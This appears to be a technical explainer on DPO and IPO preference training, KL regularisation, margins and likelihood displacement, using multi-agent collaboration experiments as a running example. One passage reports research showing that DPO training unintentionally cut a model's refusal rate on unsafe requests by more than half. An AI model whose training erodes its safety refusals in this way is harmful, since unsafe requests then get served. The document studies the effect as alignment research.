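# DPO, IPO and the strength of KL regularisation in training language models for multi-turn collaboration

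## Training a language model to work with partners over many turns

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are methods for training a language model on pairs of replies, in which a person or another model has marked one reply as better. Both start from a model that already writes fluent text and penalise movement away from it, but they differ in how far each pair pushes the model. Researchers developed such methods mainly for single replies to a single user, in tasks such as summarising an article. More recently, some have put the trained models into groups that solve a problem together over ten or fifteen turns. In these groups, a model can keep the conversation going fluently and politely without helping the group get any nearer to an answer, a failure that a single exchange would not reveal.

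### Example replies and preference pairs

Given a context x, which may be one question or everything said so far in a conversation, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole reply y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

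π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model π is a distribution over replies. Since the probabilities of all replies add up to one, training can make one reply more likely only by making others less likely.

A model pretrained only on web text mostly continues whatever text it receives. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", for example, it might add further questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by using prompts paired with good replies to adjust the model, token by token, so that those replies become more probable. Preference training usually comes next. Developers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference model, π_ref, and measure how far the trained model has moved from it.

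SFT gives the model only replies to imitate, whereas comparisons between replies also show it which to avoid. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO.

The Wason card selection task, a puzzle from the collaboration experiments, provides an example of a comparison. A group sees four cards, say U, S, 8 and 9, and must choose the cards that would test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is U and 9, because an odd number behind the U or a vowel behind the 9 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 8 could. Suppose the group has settled on U and 8. One possible reply is "That sounds right, shall we submit?" and another is "What would a vowel on the back of the 9 tell us?" The context and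 these two replies form a preference pair, with the question as the better reply, y_w, and the agreement as the worse, y_l.

Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* that the two replies can come from the reference model or from people. In the classic procedure, human labellers then choose between them, but in the collaboration experiments a stronger model made the choice. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained intervention agents, models that join a group's dialogue to prompt reflection without giving the answer. To make the training pairs, they had GPT-4o write several candidate interventions at each turn, role-play the group's response to each, and score every candidate from 1 to 10 for its effect on progress. They then paired the highest-scoring candidate with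 the lowest.

Two undergraduates then judged 50 pairs from each of two tasks. The reported agreement (Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.92 for the card task and 0.58 for a block-weighing task, so the block-weighing labels are less reliable. In both tasks, the score reflected the group's immediate response. The procedure carried only the winning intervention forward, so the labels don't compare how two candidates would have affected the final answer.

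To turn comparisons into something a training procedure can use, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each reply a score r(x, y), often called a reward, and makes the probability of preferring one reply depend only on the difference between the scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. No finite lead gives a probability of exactly 1. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people on the whole favour A over B, B over C and C over A, although real groups of labellers may have them.

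In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards. DPO and IPO do not use a separate reward model.

### Measuring and limiting the distance from the reference

The usual measure of how far the trained model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given context it is the average, over the trained model's own replies, of the log-ratio between the new probability and the old one:

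KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The sum runs over all replies, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose that only the two replies about the cards were possible, and that the reference model gave the easy agreement a probability of 0.8 and the question about the 9 a probability of 0.2. If training brings both to 0.5, the divergence (in natural logarithms) is

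0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.193, so the order matters. Real models have too many possible replies to sum over all of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common estimate, which compares the two models' log-probabilities for each token in a sampled reply.

RLHF combines the reward and the distance in one objective, and DPO starts from the same one:

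maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over contexts and the trained model's replies, and β sets the strength of the regularisation, which pulls the trained model towards the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO keeps the penalty, with coefficient τ, but replaces the reward with the probability that a reply would be preferred to one from a fixed comparison model.

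The objective with a reward has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use to derive DPO. The best model multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the question about the 9 earns one point more than the agreement, the solution looks like this:

| β | Probability of the question | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
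| 5 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

At β = 5 the trained model hardly differs from the reference, although asking the question earns a clearly higher reward. At β = 0.1 it asks the question almost every time. These results are for the solutions of the objective, and a real training run may stop well short of them.

The starting probability matters as much as β. If the reference model had given the question a probability of 0.1 per cent, the solution would raise it to only about 0.3 per cent at β = 1, but to 96 per cent at β = 0.1. A reply with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

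Developers accept this pull partly to preserve fluency. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference model as the store of fluency, instruction-following behaviour and a general sense of which replies are reasonable. Preference pairs carry little of this information, because both replies in a pair are often well formed. Developers also accept the pull because reward models make mistakes, and training on the reward alone can lead a model to replies that score highly only because of those mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the penalty keeps the model near the text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

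Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who trained models on a new task by several methods and measured the change in performance on old tasks. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's data, correlated closely with the drop in performance on old tasks (R² = 0.96). This is a good reason to monitor KL divergence, but it doesn't establish how much to allow for a particular task, since training may need to remove some of the reference model's habits.

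All these arguments depend on the reference model being worth staying near, and it is unclear whether that holds for collaboration. Nath and colleagues built their reference model by fine-tuning the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on only the preferred interventions. Such a model can write a plausible intervention and still give a low probability to the one a confused group needs. In that case, a strong KL penalty preserves this weakness along with the model's fluency.

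### What partners and later turns add

In standard RLHF, the prompts come from a dataset, and the model's reply has no influence on the next prompt. Lambert compares this to a one-step decision with one prompt, one reply and one reward. In collaboration, each reply becomes part of the next context. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) represents the state of a dialogue as everything both sides have said, adding the latest intervention and the response to it after every turn. By the eighth turn, the model is responding to a conversation it has partly written. If its early replies were vague, the context now contains those replies and the partners' responses to them, and the training pairs may have included few contexts of that kind.

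The partners also stand between a reply and its effect. They may misread it, accept half of it or carry on as before. Nath and colleagues describe this with a modified-action Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which something alters an action before it takes effect. If π_I is the intervention agent and π_C the group, the probability that action a takes effect in state s is

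P(a|s) = Σ π_I(a′|s) × π_C(a|s, a′)

where the sum runs over the interventions a′ that the agent might make. In their example the cards are D, A, 4 and 7. The agent suggests turning over an odd number, which is right, but does not add that the 4 should stay where it is. The group turns over A, 7 and 4, and its answer is wrong.

Nath and Krishnaswamy train the group member who receives interventions rather than the one who makes them, and they argue that a good collaborator should reject a misleading intervention, such as advice to turn over the 8. A partner who ignores a suggestion has therefore not necessarily failed, and the model that made the suggestion should be able to respond usefully.

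Nath and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO both optimise the intervention as the agent words it, without accounting for what the group does to it. This is a reason to expect trouble from either method in a group, but not to expect more from IPO, because the proof applies to both.

Success depends on the group's final result. In the card task, the strictest score requires the final submission to contain exactly the right cards. In the Weights Task, a group uses a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks. The scores depend on the group's common ground, meaning the propositions about the blocks that its members have agreed on, and on how many of those propositions are true. A reply that looks harmless on its own may still use up one of a limited number of turns.

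### Stalls and loops

A stall is a run of turns in which the dialogue continues but the task does not advance. A loop is a stall in which the same reply or action recurs with little or no change. Suppose Ana and Ben are given the cards U, S, 8 and 9 and have chosen U and 8. The model praises their reasoning and asks whether they are both happy with the choice, and Ana says that she is. The model then asks whether anyone has something to add, and Ben says no, since U and 8 cover the vowel and the even number. Next the model suggests reviewing the decision, and Ana arrives at U and 8 again. This is a stall because no card has gained or lost support and nobody has mentioned the 9. The model's three interventions differ, so it is not a loop, but it would be one if the model had asked "Are you both happy with U and 8?" three times in a row.

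A group can advance by agreeing on a new true proposition, dropping a false one, or bringing a neglected card into the discussion. Adding sentences is not enough. If the group keeps talking after it has found the right answer, those turns should not count as a stall, because the task is already finished.

Repetition alone is a poor sign of a loop. If Ben ignores the question about the 9 and the model asks it again, the second attempt may work. Nath and colleagues were surprised to find that some groups built more common ground when the experimenters told members to acknowledge interventions and then carry on with their own reasoning. They suggest that the members may have kept rephrasing the same claims about the blocks until they settled on a shared set of beliefs. A count of repeated phrases would have recorded some of that progress as looping.

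In the same experiments, groups with a DPO-trained agent did better on several measures than groups with an IPO-trained one. The difference may be due to how strongly each method regularises. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* relays a warning from IPO's inventors that DPO may regularise too weakly and produce models that always choose the same reply, which IPO's loss aims to prevent. An IPO-trained model might therefore keep more of the reference model's habits, including its unhelpful ones. However, *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared the two methods on a puzzle-solving test and attributes IPO's better results on unfamiliar problems to its stronger regularisation.

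When a DPO-trained partner does better than an IPO-trained one, the cause may be that IPO kept its model too close to a weak reference model. This explains the results of the collaboration experiments only if the IPO-trained model stayed closer to its reference than the DPO-trained one did, the reference was weak at what the groups needed, and staying close to it caused the stalls. Each of these conditions could be false while the others are true.

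## How DPO turns preference pairs into an update

The size of the update each loss makes on a preference pair, and when that update shrinks, partly determine whether DPO moves a model further from its reference than IPO does. DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective by a short derivation and needs only four log-probabilities per pair.

### From the regularised objective to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution of the regularised objective:

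π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all replies. Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β over the model's own replies. Substituting the formula for π* turns this average into KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best model.

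Since nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β × log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the context, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(βh)

h = log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

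Here h is the margin, the rise in the log-odds of the better reply over the worse one since the reference model.

The card example shows the cancellation. At β = 0.5, the best model raised the probability of the question about the 9 from 0.2 to 0.65. The log-ratio is then 1.18 for the question and −0.82 for the easy agreement. Multiplying by β gives 0.59 and −0.41, and adding β × log Z(x), which is 0.41, to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0. The two responses differ by one point with or without that term.

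DPO replaces π* in this formula with the model in training and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That means minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(βh)

In theory, dropping Z(x) loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same preferences and the same best model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the context. They also prove that a log-ratio can represent any reward up to such an amount if the reference model gives every reply a nonzero probability.

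Training usually starts from a copy of the reference model, so at first h is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for every pair. Each update uses the log-probabilities of both replies under both models. Training does not require the model to generate text, and the calculation does not include a KL divergence. It uses only the reference model's probabilities for the two replies in each pair, so a developer who wants to know how far the model has moved on other replies has to measure that separately.

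### The size of each push

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. For one pair it is

∇loss = −βσ(−βh) × [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

Moving against this gradient raises the log-probability of the better reply and lowers that of the worse one. The weight βσ(−βh) scales the gradient. It starts at β/2 and approaches β if the model moves far towards the worse reply. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, because the logistic function is always positive.

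| Margin h | Odds of the better reply, relative to the reference | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/148 | 0.062 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 0.0007 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. The larger value gives a stronger push at the start but restrains the model later, because the push fades faster as the margin h grows. At a margin of 20, the push has almost vanished with β = 0.5, while with β = 0.1 it still has about a quarter of its initial strength. A margin of 50 is plausible for replies of ordinary length, because h adds up changes over all their tokens. If each reply has 50 tokens, the margin reaches 50 when the log-probability of each token rises by an average of 0.5 in the preferred reply and falls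 by the same amount in the rejected one.

The fading weight also protects fluency. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of the better reply and lowers that of the worse one without this weight. On the summarisation task, unlikelihood training produced summaries that broke down into the word "when" repeated dozens of times, which they attribute to lowering probabilities without constraint. The repetition occurred within single replies, not across the turns of a dialogue, but it is a reason not to treat repetition alone as a sign that a model has stayed too close to its reference.

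Because h measures change since the reference, the weight does not depend on which reply is now more probable under the model. Suppose the reference gave the question about the 9 a probability of 0.001 and the agreement 0.999. A margin of 5 raises the question's probability only to 0.13, and the two replies become equally likely only at a margin of 6.9. If the reference had given each reply a probability of 0.5, the same margin of 5 would have produced the same loss and weight, but the question's probability would have risen to 0.993.

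Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call the corresponding measure of success contextual preference accuracy. It is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred reply a higher probability, relative to the other reply, than the reference does. A model can score perfectly on it and still favour the worse reply in every pair. This matters when the reference is weak, since DPO does not make a larger update on a pair just because the reference was badly wrong on it.

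A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly still gets the full initial weight in the update. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference that is ideal for some prompts and poor for others. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if DPO training improves the model on the poor prompts, it must also move the model away from the ideal on the prompts where the reference was ideal. The result covers a broad family of losses that includes IPO, so it gives no reason to prefer either method.

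### Preferences that always go the same way

How large a margin DPO aims for depends on how often the better reply wins. If people compare the same two replies many times and a proportion p prefers y_w, the average loss is

−p × log σ(βh) − (1 − p) × log σ(−βh)

Its slope with respect to h is β × (σ(βh) − p), which is zero when σ(βh) = p. The best margin is therefore

h = log( p/(1 − p) ) / β

Wills and colleagues prove the general version, in which the best scaled margin βh for every pair is the log-odds of the preference.

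| Share preferring the better reply | Best margin at β = 0.1 | Best margin at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The model may not be able to reach all these margins at once. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer reply A to B and 80 per cent prefer B to C. DPO treats the log-odds of each preference as a difference between two scores, so the log-odds for A over B and B over C must add up to those for A over C. This implies that 94 per cent of people prefer A to C. If the real figure is only 80 per cent, DPO cannot fit all three preferences, even though they are not circular. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model does not remove this error.

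The bottom row of the table matters more for the distance from the reference. When the better reply always wins, a larger margin always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, points out that the best model then gives the worse reply a probability of zero. The paper argues that the KL penalty weakens as the preferences become more certain.

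Many datasets record only one label for each pair, which makes the preferences look certain. A reply that 80 per cent of people would prefer then appears to win every time, and even with three labels there is a 51 per cent chance that all three favour it. Hu and colleagues show that with one label per pair, for every positive β, the minimiser of DPO's loss does not depend on the reference model. The training pairs that Nath and colleagues built for the collaboration experiments have one label each, since each turn supplied one winner and one loser.

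In theory, standard RLHF has the same problem of infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits and assigns finite rewards that the KL penalty can still balance. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. IPO restores a limit by giving each preference pair a finite target.

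In practice, DPO-trained models do retain traces of the reference, and more at larger values of β. Hu and colleagues attribute this to limits on training, such as early stopping. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024), an earlier version of their work, proves that under such limits DPO and the RLHF objective can lead to different models. In a test with three possible replies, they added the same penalty on the size of the model's parameters to both methods. The results agreed when the penalty was zero and diverged as it grew. A real DPO run therefore doesn't reliably produce the probabilities that the exact solution gives for the same β.

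DPO's loss on a preference pair keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, without limit. A DPO-trained model therefore plausibly moves further from the reference model than an IPO-trained one, but this doesn't establish how far any particular model moved.

### When both replies lose probability

DPO trains only the difference between the two log-ratios, so the better reply can become less probable as long as the worse one falls faster. Suppose there are three kinds of reply in the card task:

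| | Question about the 9 (better) | Easy agreement (worse) | All other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Outcome A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Outcome B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

In both outcomes, the odds of the question over the agreement are seven times what they were before, so h is 1.95 and the loss at β = 0.1 is 0.60. Outcome A is what the developers wanted. In outcome B, the model asks the useful question half as often as before and usually says something that was in neither half of the pair, perhaps "Great teamwork, everyone".

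Several groups reported such falls in 2024, among them Pal and colleagues, who linked them to pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and reproduced it by training models on a single prompt with one-word replies, with a new prompt for each of ten runs. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the average probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", so the fall was harmless. When they trained the smaller OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained.

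They explain this through the model's internal representations. If two replies have similar representations, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other largely cancel, leaving only the direction in which the two differ. Other words that lie in that direction become more probable. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the direction in which they differ can have little to do with refusing.

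Razin and colleagues turned this into a similarity score computed from the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs, each group with a different level of similarity. Preferred replies lost more probability in groups with more similar pairs, and gained probability in the least similar groups. The number of edits separating two replies, the measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict these losses. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO, so displacement is not unique to DPO.

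Later papers suggest other causes of the same outcome. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that an update to one reply also affects others with a similar meaning, which could lower the probability of the preferred reply. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the logarithm in the loss, which amplifies the effect of the rejected reply even when both probabilities move in the intended directions.

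Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the derivation of the DPO loss. They write the KL divergence as a sum of π_ref × t log t, where t is the ratio of a reply's new probability to its reference probability. The function t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, where it is negative. The sum over all replies still cannot be negative, because the probabilities must add up to one. But the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the replies in the dataset, which can be negative. The best solutions under this restricted penalty give both replies in a pair at most 37 per cent of their reference probability whenever some reply outside the pair has at least as high a reward, which is very likely among so many possible replies. Since the loss also follows from the full penalty, this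 proves that displacement is compatible with the loss, but not that every run will suffer from it.

The harm depends on which replies gain the probability. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign. But when they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. In over 70 per cent of the training pairs, both replies were refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few replies are correct and making them less likely is harmful. The card task also has a single correct answer, although many interventions could help a group to find it.

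The most relevant result for a weak reference comes from the theoretical analysis in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), which finds that the lost probability can flow to replies outside the pair, particularly those that were already likely after SFT. If an SFT model often offered bland encouragement, DPO could make it do so more often while still ranking every pair in the dataset correctly. A stall in a DPO-trained model might then come from displacement, and not necessarily from a stronger pull towards the reference. The collaboration data may carry this risk because GPT-4o wrote both interventions in a pair for the same moment in a dialogue, so the model may represent them similarly even when their scores differ.

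### Adding a likelihood term

The standard repair adds a term that rewards the model for keeping the better reply probable:

loss = −log σ(βh) − λ × log π(y_w|x)

The coefficient λ sets its strength. With λ = 0.1, outcome A in the card example has a loss of 0.65 and outcome B a loss of 0.83, so training now favours A, in which the model asks the question more often. Liu and colleagues describe a similar approach in SLiC-HF, a method from around the same time as DPO, which combines a different ranking loss with a likelihood term on either a high-quality reply from the SFT data or the SFT model's own top-ranked reply. Pal and colleagues proposed DPOP, a more selective variant whose penalty applies only when the better reply has become less probable than under the reference.

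In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding the likelihood term prevented the fall in refusals. Training with ordinary DPO on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar replies raised the refusal rate further. Their results suggest that choosing pairs with distinct replies works better than adding the term, at least when a dataset contains many pairs with nearly identical replies. Pipano and colleagues instead change the penalty, so that the effective β for a reply rises as its probability falls. They report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance after training on summaries of Reddit posts.

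The likelihood term has more relative influence as the margin grows during training. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, DPO's own push on the better reply is five times as strong as the likelihood term's at the start, but about fifteen times weaker by a margin of 50. Late training on such pairs is then close to ordinary SFT on the preferred replies. Nath and colleagues had already trained their reference model this way, so in their setting the term would mostly continue that training.

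The term also does not keep the model near the reference. It raises the probability of the better reply in each pair, whatever probability the reference gave it. If that reply is always preferred, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of one and the worse reply a probability of zero, so the margin that minimises the loss is still infinite.

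## How IPO sets a finite target for each pair

IPO replaces the Bradley–Terry reward, which can grow without limit, with the share of comparisons a reply would win. Because this share cannot exceed one, the best margin stays finite even when one reply always wins.

### One objective, two rewards

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive both methods from a single objective. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a person prefers reply y to reply y′ in a given context, and let μ be the distribution that supplies replies for comparison. The best model maximises

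E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) ] − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the trained model and y′ from μ. The function Ψ (psi) can be any function that never falls as the probability rises. It sets how much credit a reply earns for winning a given share of comparisons.

DPO corresponds to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect which language model is best. The objective therefore has the same solution as RLHF, and so as DPO.

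Log-odds change fastest when a probability is near 0 or 100 per cent. Raising a reply's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent adds about 0.4 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 99 to 99.33 per cent. Raising it from 99 to 100 per cent adds an infinite amount. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's overfitting partly to this unbounded function.

IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives the method its name. The reward for a reply is then its average win rate against replies from μ, written p(y ≻ μ), and the exact solution is

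π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( p(y ≻ μ)/τ )

Two win rates can differ by at most one, so training to this solution can raise the log-odds of one reply over another by at most 1/τ. That limit is 10 at τ = 0.1 and 1 at τ = 1. A larger τ therefore keeps the solution closer to the reference even when every label agrees, whereas a larger β in DPO does not.

### From win rates to a squared loss

The solution fixes the margin between any two replies:

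h*(y, y′) = ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ) / τ

A developer who knew the win rates could train the model by minimising the squared difference between its margins and these values. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this loss has a single minimum, at the best model, if μ covers the same replies as the reference model.

In practice a dataset records only which reply won. Let I be 1 if y won and 0 if y′ won. The paper replaces the unknown target with I/τ, which gives the loss

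E[ (h − I/τ)² ]

This substitution works over all pairs together, even though it looks wrong for a single pair. For one pair, the average of I is the chance that y beats y′, which generally differs from the gap between their average win rates. But h is a quantity for y minus the same quantity for y′, so if both replies are drawn independently from μ, the discrepancies cancel and the two losses differ only by a constant.

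Each recorded comparison enters the loss twice, once as y_w against y_l with I = 1 and once in reverse with I = 0. Reversing the pair only changes the sign of h, so the average is

½ × [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

The published version multiplies this loss by τ, which changes the size of the updates but not where its minimum lies. At τ = 0.1, the target margin for every pair is 5.

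The collaboration data does not meet the assumption of independent draws, because each pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates. IPO still sets a target of 1/(2τ) for each pair, but the model that minimises the loss may not be the one that maximises average win rate minus the KL penalty.

The IPO loss pulls the margin back once it passes the target. Gradient descent weights the change in the two log-probabilities by 1/τ − 2h, where h is the margin. At τ = 0.1, this weight is 10 at the start, zero at a margin of 5 and −10 at 10. A negative weight reverses the update, so the better reply loses probability relative to the worse one. DPO's weight never changes sign, and at β = 0.1 it still has 54 per cent of its initial strength at a margin of 10.

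Margins overshoot in practice because all pairs share the model's parameters. Training on hundreds of dialogues in which a question is preferred to easy agreement could raise one pair's margin to 10 even if that pair contributes little. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO and IPO as members of one family of losses that differ in shape. DPO's logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while IPO's squared loss rises once the margin passes its target. The hinge loss used in SLiC lies between them, since it goes flat at its target. They conclude that the squared and hinge losses regularise more strongly than the logistic loss at the same coefficient.

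A margin of 5 is small for a whole reply. If both replies are 50 tokens long, the model reaches it when each token's log-probability rises by an average of 0.05 in the preferred reply and falls by the same amount in the rejected one. If the software averages log-probabilities over tokens, the same target allows much larger changes per token.

### The margins DPO and IPO aim for

A world with only two replies makes the difference easy to calculate. If a share p of people prefer the better reply, its average win rate exceeds the other's by p − ½, whatever the mix of replies in μ. IPO's best margin is therefore

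h = (p − ½)/τ

DPO's target is log(p/(1 − p))/β. The table compares the two methods' targets at β = τ = 0.1. It also shows the probability the trained model would give the question about the 9 if the reference model gave that question 0.2 and the easy agreement 0.8.

| Share preferring the question | DPO's best margin | Probability of the question (DPO) | IPO's best margin | Probability of the question (IPO) |
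|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | above 0.9999 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | above 0.9999 | 4 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | above 0.9999 | 4.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 5 | 0.97 |

When 60 per cent of people prefer the question, DPO makes it the usual reply, while IPO leaves the agreement more likely than the question. Staying closer to the reference is sensible if there was good reason for the reference to favour the agreement, but a drawback if the reference was merely bland. IPO's target is a fixed shift from the reference, so if the reference favours one reply strongly enough, the trained model keeps that ranking even when the loss is zero, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out.

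Part of the contrast in the table is only a difference of scale. For nearly even preferences, the log-odds are about 4 × (p − ½), so DPO's best margin is about four times IPO's when β equals τ. Tang and colleagues approximate the losses near a margin of zero, and their result implies the same factor after adjusting for their different definition of IPO's coefficient (their target is 1/β). Setting β to 0.4 and leaving τ at 0.1 lowers DPO's best margin to 1.0 at p = 0.6 and 5.5 at p = 0.9, but it is still 11.5 at p = 0.99 and infinite at p = 1.

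Changing β can therefore remove most of the gap between DPO and IPO for mild preferences, but not for preferences that are certain. An experiment that gives both methods the same "beta" does not compare them at equal regularisation strength.

### Experiments with small sets of replies

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on bandit problems, in which a learner chooses among a fixed set of options. The problems had no context and involved no language model. They solved the simplest case exactly, and for the others they trained a table with one adjustable number per option. The reference gave every option the same probability.

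In the simplest case, there are two options and one always wins. DPO's solution gives the winner a probability of 1 at every value of τ (the paper uses τ for both methods). IPO's solution gives it 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10.

The next experiment had three options, a, b and c, and compared each pair once. Option a beat both b and c, and b beat c. The researchers trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on a at every τ they tried, whereas IPO kept some on the other options when τ was large.

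At τ = 0.1, IPO's target for each pair is a margin of 5, but the three margins cannot all equal 5 because the margins of a over b and b over c must add up to the margin of a over c. The loss is lowest when the margins are 3.3, 3.3 and 6.7, which gives response a a probability of 0.96. At τ = 1, the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. A margin can therefore exceed the target for its own pair, although it stays within the overall limit of 1/τ.

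Another experiment included an option, c, that never wins a comparison. The paper reports that DPO drove c's probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. The printed dataset seems to contain a mistake, since it lists only a beating b and b beating a. Those comparisons contain no information about c, so they could not have produced the reported result. The description fits a dataset in which c also appears and loses. The authors argue that real datasets often contain many replies that never win, because the datasets are small and the number of possible replies is huge.

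They also tested four options with partly circular preferences. Option 1 beats option 2 in 99 per cent of comparisons, option 2 beats option 3 in 75 per cent, and option 3 beats option 1 in 75 per cent. Option 4 beats each of the others in 75 per cent. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured option 4 and DPO favoured option 1, which they attribute to option 1 beating option 2 almost every time.

That explanation seems incomplete. At the minimum of DPO's loss, each option's predicted wins match its actual wins. If the data contain every pair equally often and the reference is uniform, DPO therefore ranks options by average win rate, as IPO does. Option 4 has an average of 0.69 and option 1 has 0.50, so DPO should have chosen option 4 too. Its choice of option 1 probably depends on which comparisons the experiment sampled. The paper does not specify them.

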